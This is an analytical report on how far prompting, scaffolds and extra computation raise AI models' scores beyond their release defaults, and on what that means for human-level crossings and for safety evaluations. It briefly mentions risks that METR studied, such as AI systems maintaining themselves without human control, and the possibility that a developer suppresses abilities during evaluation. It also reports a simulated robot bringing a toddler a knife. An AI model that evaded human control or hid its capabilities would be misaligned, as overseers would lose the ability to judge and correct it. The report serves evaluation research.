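*ARC-AGI-3* describes chain-of-thought prompting as an early case of this movement. Outside researchers first used it as a wrapper around existing models, and OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually released it as o1. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas from today's scaffolds to follow the same route. Partly for this reason, it has kept specialised scaffolds off its official leaderboard. A separate community leaderboard includes them.

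Some users have already removed parts of their scaffolds. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2, AJ Orbach, chief executive of the data company Triple Whale, described replacing a fragile system of several agents with a single agent. Orbach said the new agent was faster, much easier to maintain, and no longer needed lengthy standing instructions. OpenAI chose this testimonial for a product launch, and it includes no measurements of how well either system worked. But it fits the evidence from Liu and Han, who removed tools from Claude Code without noticeably hurting Opus 5. Triple Whale dropped the division of labour between agents, which a stronger model could manage by itself, but kept more than 20 tools for access to information and software.

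Other parts become more useful as models improve. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code while playing. The model wrote its own tools for each game, such as programs to read the board, predict the effect of a move and search for a route. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

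A weaker model would presumably gain less from this freedom because more of its tools would be wrong. But the approach doesn't require a leading model. In the first round of the 2026 ARC competition, ARC Prize gave first place to an entry in which a small open model played by writing and running Python.

### Does extra computation count as elicitation?

The elicitation gap excludes only retraining, so it includes gains from making 8,000 attempts at a puzzle as well as those from a better prompt. A skilled and well-funded user could get those answers from the model, so an evaluator who wants to know the most it could do should include them.

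Enough computation can solve some problems with very little help from a model. ARC Prize estimated in 2024 that a brute-force search with no AI could solve at least half of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, but that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. A model that needed that many attempts would be contributing almost nothing. Greenblatt's method needed about 8,000. Greenblatt argued that a few thousand random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must already have been producing programs close to the right one.

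A scaffold can also contain the solution. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released one that replays human moves to score 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a score that doesn't measure the model's ability. Most scaffolds fall somewhere between this one and a loop that adds no knowledge of the task. Greenblatt spent six days writing example solutions and finding better ways to represent the grids, and some of the resulting score reflects Greenblatt's knowledge of the puzzles.

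It seems reasonable to count extra computation as elicitation when the model supplies the ideas and the scaffold only collects, tests and selects them. The cost should then be reported with the result. Greenblatt estimated that raising the score from 50% to 70% would have taken about 2 million programs per puzzle, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the budget. Cost also matters when judging whether training absorbed the gain. OpenAI's o3 preview surpassed Greenblatt's score without an outside scaffold, but it still relied on expensive run-time computation, at $4,500 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro's cost of $11.64 per puzzle is much better evidence that training had made the ability easy to use.

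### Why checkable tasks gain most

On the original ARC-AGI, each task's examples filter out nearly all wrong programs, so a search can turn much of a model's pass@k into its score. When there is nothing to test an answer against, a scaffold may have to rely on voting, which did little for o1-preview on medical questions. Proofs fall in between, because a model can often find an error in a proof that it couldn't have written correctly.

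The same checks also make RLVR possible. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a task only when the base model knows enough about the subject and the task provides an exact measure of correctness. Loops tend to work best under the same conditions. Outsiders therefore get their largest gains from loops in areas where developers can most easily train the next model not to need them.

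Developers can extend training to tasks that lack such a check, but they first have to build one. Shao and colleagues needed expert grades to train their first proof checker. Once it was good enough, they had it examine each new proof many times and based the grades on the faults it confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human grading. This would be harder for a business plan or a legal strategy, because experts may disagree about what counts as a fault and the results may take years to appear.

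### The problem with selected successes

Like the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey, these cases became known because they worked, so we can't tell from them how often a capable team tries such a loop and gets nothing. Published failures, such as Problem 6 at the Olympiad, are usually part of a successful project.

The tests are also unusually favourable to scaffolds, because they consist of short, self-contained problems with definite answers, and the scaffolds' builders knew what kind of problem to expect. ARC Prize noted that the refinement scaffolds it had seen were specific to one domain. Greenblatt warned that great effort could raise ARC-AGI scores in ways that might not carry over to more realistic work. The strongest counterexample is the university mathematics competition, where an independent group ran an existing pipeline on new problems from a broader syllabus, although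 the task was still writing proofs.

A few cases also can't establish a typical size for the gain. An Olympiad has so few problems that each is worth about 17 percentage points. With the same scaffold and model, the gain was 97 points on one ARC-AGI-3 game and zero on another, so reporting only one of them would have given a very different impression.

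## What this implies for sudden crossings of human level

A human-level crossing happens when an AI system first exceeds a stated human score on a task. If training absorbs gains that people would otherwise have found after a model's release, crossings should happen closer to release, but they won't necessarily be smaller or easier to predict.

### A simple model

Let $s$ be a model's default score at release, $g(t)$ the largest gain that anyone has found $t$ months later without retraining it, and $h$ the human score. The crossing happens at the earliest time when:

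$$s + g(t) > h$$

In an invented example, people score 70 on a test, the previous model scored 45, and its successor scores 60 by default. Five months after release, somebody finds a prompt that adds another 15 points, which raises the best score to 75 and past the human score. Anyone who tested the model only at release would miss the crossing.

Now suppose the developer trains the same habit into the model before release. The default score on release day is 75, so the best score rises from 45 to 75 at once, and the crossing comes five months earlier. The total rise is still 30 points, but it comes in one step instead of two.

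How large that step looks depends on which score people were following. If the prompt also adds 15 points to the previous model's score, and somebody has tried it, the best known score before the release is already 60. The release then raises the best known score by only 15 points, although the default score rises by 30. Finding the highest score the current model can reach is therefore one way to make the next release less surprising.

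When extra computation can raise the score, the date of crossing depends on how much someone will spend per task. Suppose that no prompt helps, but in month 3 somebody publishes a search method that adds 2 points each time the number of attempts doubles. With $n$ attempts, the score is $60 + 2\log_2 n$, which reaches the human score of 70 at 32 attempts. At 50 cents an attempt, matching that score costs $16 per task, and beating it costs slightly more. A company with that budget can cross in month 3. Someone who will pay only about $1 must wait roughly two years if prices halve every six months, unless a better model arrives sooner.

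A crossing is also a poor measure of how much has changed. In this example, a rise from 69 to 71 crosses the human score and a rise from 30 to 65 doesn't.

### How long the lags were

Medical exam questions and the ARC-AGI puzzles are the clearest real cases. The table combines the results already described with release dates from Epoch AI. Only the last two rows use a human benchmark. In the other rows, the threshold is roughly the score that an outside method reached, which still shows how long later models took to match it.

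| Test and mark | Model and release date | Passed with added methods | Later model that passed unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 90% | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Medprompt, November 2023 (8 months) | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 (18 months) |
| Original ARC-AGI, 43% | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Greenblatt's search, June 2024 (about 1 month) | o3 preview, December 2024 (7 months) |
| ARC-AGI-2, 54% | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Poetiq's loop, 20 November 2025 (2 days; verified 5 December) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 (23 days) |
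| ARC-AGI-2, average human score of 60% | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Poetiq's loop, December 2025 (under 3 weeks) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 (10 weeks) |
| ARC-AGI-3, human move counts | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's own memory features (release day) | – |

The times in brackets run from the release of the model in the second column. Another model may have passed some of these marks earlier, so the dates in the last column are upper limits.

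Outside methods took eight months to appear for GPT-4 and two days for Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq could hardly have designed its loop in two days, so it must have had most of it ready. Once a general scaffold exists, people can try it on each new model almost immediately, so a long wait to discover the right method is now less likely on tasks of this kind.

The outside methods also led for less time in the later cases. Medprompt was about ten months ahead of o1-preview and Greenblatt's search about six months ahead of o3, while Poetiq's two leads lasted three weeks and about two months. These are only four successes on three tests, and developers were releasing models more often by the end, so they don't establish a trend. When outside methods worked, they reached a later model's score roughly three weeks to ten months early, usually at a much higher price per answer.

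ARC-AGI-3 is the nearest real case to a crossing on release day. OpenAI reported the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and described the model as having effectively matched people on the benchmark, so outsiders did not have to discover the crossing later. The memory features alone can't explain the jump, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, had scored only 38.3% with them on the easier public games.

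Some of the abruptness may come from the test. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules, although it had expected them to need many more moves even when they could finish a game. A model that doesn't understand the rules wastes moves, and the scoring formula penalises wasted moves heavily. A moderate improvement in working out rules could therefore turn many very low scores into nearly perfect ones.

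### Historical ciphers

Sometimes a model can already do a task on release day, but nobody knows until someone tries it. Two examples from autumn 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a success came from the new model, a scaffold, or simply someone trying the task.

Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that Church gave the model one blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, jobs that usually need different specialists.

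The 217 years overstate how hard the letter was to solve. According to *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, the letter had lain ignored in an online archive, and solving it without digital tools might have taken weeks. Church explained that historians often leave such ciphers alone because they have more important problems. The model's six hours should therefore be compared with a few weeks of human work that nobody had chosen to do.

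Lack of attention is a weaker explanation for the other ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps a public list of unsolved ciphers that a small community of enthusiasts follows. Tomokiyo told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*), so the solutions began within about two weeks of its release. Enthusiasts had been able to use earlier models for years, and researchers were already developing specialised AI for ciphers.

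The timing suggests that better models were the main cause. Some solvers used Anthropic's models, so the improvement wasn't unique to GPT-6 Astra. Nothing in the reports suggests that an elaborate scaffold was necessary, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. But early successes probably encouraged more people to try, which would also produce a burst of solutions. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on the same ciphers would help separate the two effects, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

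### Controlling robots

Language models' skill with robots also seemed to appear suddenly, though people had been testing it for some time. The Decoder describes an earlier system, CaP-Agent0, in which a language model writes code to control a robot. The models did poorly without building blocks designed by people, but a scaffold made up much of the difference. With no extra training, the system did about as well as π0.5, a model built for robot control, when testers changed the positions of objects. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several language models on robots that included a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot.

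GPT-6 Astra then did much better than people expected. Williams recounts that its skill at 3D modelling made people wonder whether it could control robots. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five rounds, the result was very good. This discovery came about a week after the model's release and required little beyond the arm and someone curious enough to try it.

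Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) provides broader evidence that the models had improved. Its index measures the best robot-control system's ability relative to an older system, π0. This measure rose 2.4-fold in the year to August, then more than ninefold in the three months to late November 2026. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed only for robots. On precision tasks, the best system's odds of success rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress.

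How people connect a model to a robot still makes a large difference to how well it performs. In a study for the data company Toloka, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model controlled the robot's movements directly from camera images, it succeeded on 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection test. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded on 25% of attempts at a simpler one. Anyone who had tried only the list would have concluded the model was bad at the job.

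Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. Artificial Analysis then scored it on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is below human level, since people would presumably succeed at ordinary household tasks far more often. The score also reflects both the model's ability and the notes and code it saved from practice.

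For robots, then, better models seem to have caused most of the jump, while the control method determined how much of the models' ability people could see. Berman and colleagues had already tried language models on a humanoid before November, in their July experiments.

### Is there a large overhang?

People who think the elicitation overhang is large point to GPT-3. When OpenAI released it in 2020, nobody knew most of the things people would later get it to do. Developers now put far more work into building the next model than into exploring what the current one can do. In three years, people will probably know much more about how to use today's models. That suggests these models already have abilities that nobody has found and that people could easily assume they lack.

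If this is right, it undermines safety policies that take effect when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. By the time a test shows that a model has reached that level, its real ability may be well beyond it. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because developers can't take them back.

Sceptics reply that scaffolds add little where people have tried hardest to improve them. METR's work on GPT-4 scaffolds gained much less than OpenAI's post-training did, and Liu and Han found almost no average difference between Claude Code and a minimal scaffold. On coding benchmarks, waiting six months for a better model has often helped more than improving the software around the old one. They also argue that many failures look like poor reasoning, such as misunderstanding an unfamiliar program, which scaffolds can't easily fix.

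The same sceptics can accept that reasoning models revealed another kind of overhang. Developers found that fairly modest further training could greatly improve models they already had. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chat model, V3, and released the two 25 days apart. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gap equals nearly six months of progress at the rate since September 2024.

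This post-training overhang can cause crossings as sudden as those from the elicitation gap, though the two are distinct. Only the developer can exploit it in a closed model, so the jump usually comes with a new release. But anyone with enough computing power and skill can retrain a downloadable model, so an old one may cross a threshold long after evaluators have stopped watching it. No one knows how much post-training overhang remains.

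The disagreement is partly about which tasks to look at. The sceptics have the better evidence for coding and mathematics, where developers train heavily and programs can check the answers. Developers have done far less training and scaffold work for tasks like running a shop or organising an event, so more hidden ability may remain there. One way to estimate a limit is to assume that better elicitation could make a model as good at these untidy tasks as it already is at the checkable ones. This is a useful cautious assumption, but nobody knows how well skill carries over from one kind of task to the other.

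The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest version of the overhang argument. If old models could match new ones with the right methods, OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.6 Sol's memory should have brought it much closer to GPT-6 Astra than it did. But people worked on GPT-5.6 Sol for only a couple of months, and the overhang argument is mainly about the methods people find over years.

### Lower bounds and safety margins

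An evaluator usually tests a model in one or two scaffolds, with a limited budget and a few weeks. METR's published time horizons come from this kind of testing. According to Starace, METR treats them as reasonable lower bounds in its paper on the method, because better elicitation can make a very large difference. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others.

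Yet in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treats benchmark results as rough *upper* bounds on what agents can do in the real world. A measured score is a lower bound on the best possible score on METR's tasks, because a better scaffold might raise it. It can still overstate real-world ability, because real work is less tidy than those tasks and agents usually do worse at it. METR gives the example of agents that can solve hour-long programming problems but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

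The upper bound is the less reliable of the two. If agents fail at running a vending machine partly because few people have built good scaffolds for it, their real-world performance could rise quickly without any change in their benchmark scores. So an evaluator who expects benchmarks to overstate real ability needs to keep checking that they still do.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows how to build a safety margin. The model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR projected it about six months ahead in these steps:

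1. It drew many plausible combinations of the model's current time horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models.
2. It moved the model's starting date 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had been using something equally capable internally before the release.
3. It extended each combination into the future and took the 97.5th percentile on each date.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying, which were a tenfold acceleration of AI research and AI systems that maintain themselves without human control.

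That margin could cover a large elicitation gain or six months of fast progress, but perhaps not both. A scaffold that doubled the time horizon would raise the worst case to nearly 27 hours, above the level METR had assessed, though METR thought so large a gain from scaffolding was unlikely. METR also warned that its projection assumed no major breakthrough. Such a projection can miss a change like reasoning training.

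Smaller choices also affect the estimate, which rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks. METR also relied, without independent verification, on OpenAI's assurances that the company had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve performance and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. An outside evaluator can find some missing techniques by experiment, but can't easily rule out that a developer has a better one.

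### Testing again after release

A margin is only a guess about what people will find later, so evaluators also need to retest. The lags on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that they should start by running the previous generation's best scaffolds on every new model, preferably before its release. Poetiq's two-day result shows how soon others will do so. After that, it also makes sense to retest when, for example, a new scaffold becomes public, new tools become available to the model, or prices fall enough to make extensive search affordable.

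Evaluators can't simply reuse adjustments from earlier tests. Starace cites Ndzomga, who examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made exact scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking helps a buyer choose a model but doesn't show whether that model has passed a fixed danger level or a human score.

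A newly discovered use is another reason to test a model again, because its behaviour may change with the task. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the tests to provoke failures, so these aren't real-world rates, but a safety test done before people began connecting such models to robots would probably have missed the problem.

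### Models that developers haven't released

The public can also see a sudden jump when progress inside a company has been steady. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by one point a month and the company releases a new version every six months. People outside the company see a six-point rise with each release, even though its staff saw the model improve a little every month.

For OpenAI's o3, for example, the delay was about four months. ARC Prize published the preview's ARC-AGI score in December 2024, and OpenAI released a version of o3 on 16 April 2025. Without that preview, the jump would have come as a surprise in April. METR's 60-day adjustment allows for this kind of delay, but it would have covered only about half of o3's. Absorption makes internal testing more important, because a gain that outsiders might once have discovered in public now often appears first inside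 the company that trains the model.

### The lag in published research

People who follow AI through academic papers may be surprised for a simpler reason: the papers often test old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited studies of what language models can do in medicine, law, programming, education and science. For each paper, they took the Epoch AI index score of the best model available when the researchers ran the test and subtracted the score of the strongest model the paper tested. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index.

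For example, a study that tested GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out would have a gap of about 21 points. The median gap was 10.85 points in the first version of the audit, which Starace cites, and 10.45 in a later revision covering 12,668 papers. Gringras and Salahshoor call this the publication elicitation gap, but it doesn't measure how much more anyone could get out of a particular model, since a paper that used the best available model with a terrible prompt would have a gap of zero.

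Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. The conversion is rough because many of the papers are older, and models without reasoning training improved by only about 6 points a year. At the slower rate, the gap is about 21 months of progress.

The test dates are uncertain too. Most papers don't give one, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that researchers ran their tests 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months at the recent rate. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers gave dates far more often than programming researchers.

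Readers need a comparison with the best model available on the day a paper appears. Setting the assumed delay to zero roughly provides this, and gives a median gap of 14.84 points, or nearly 13 months of recent progress. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. In papers published in early 2026, the strongest model tested was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, before any of its reasoning models.
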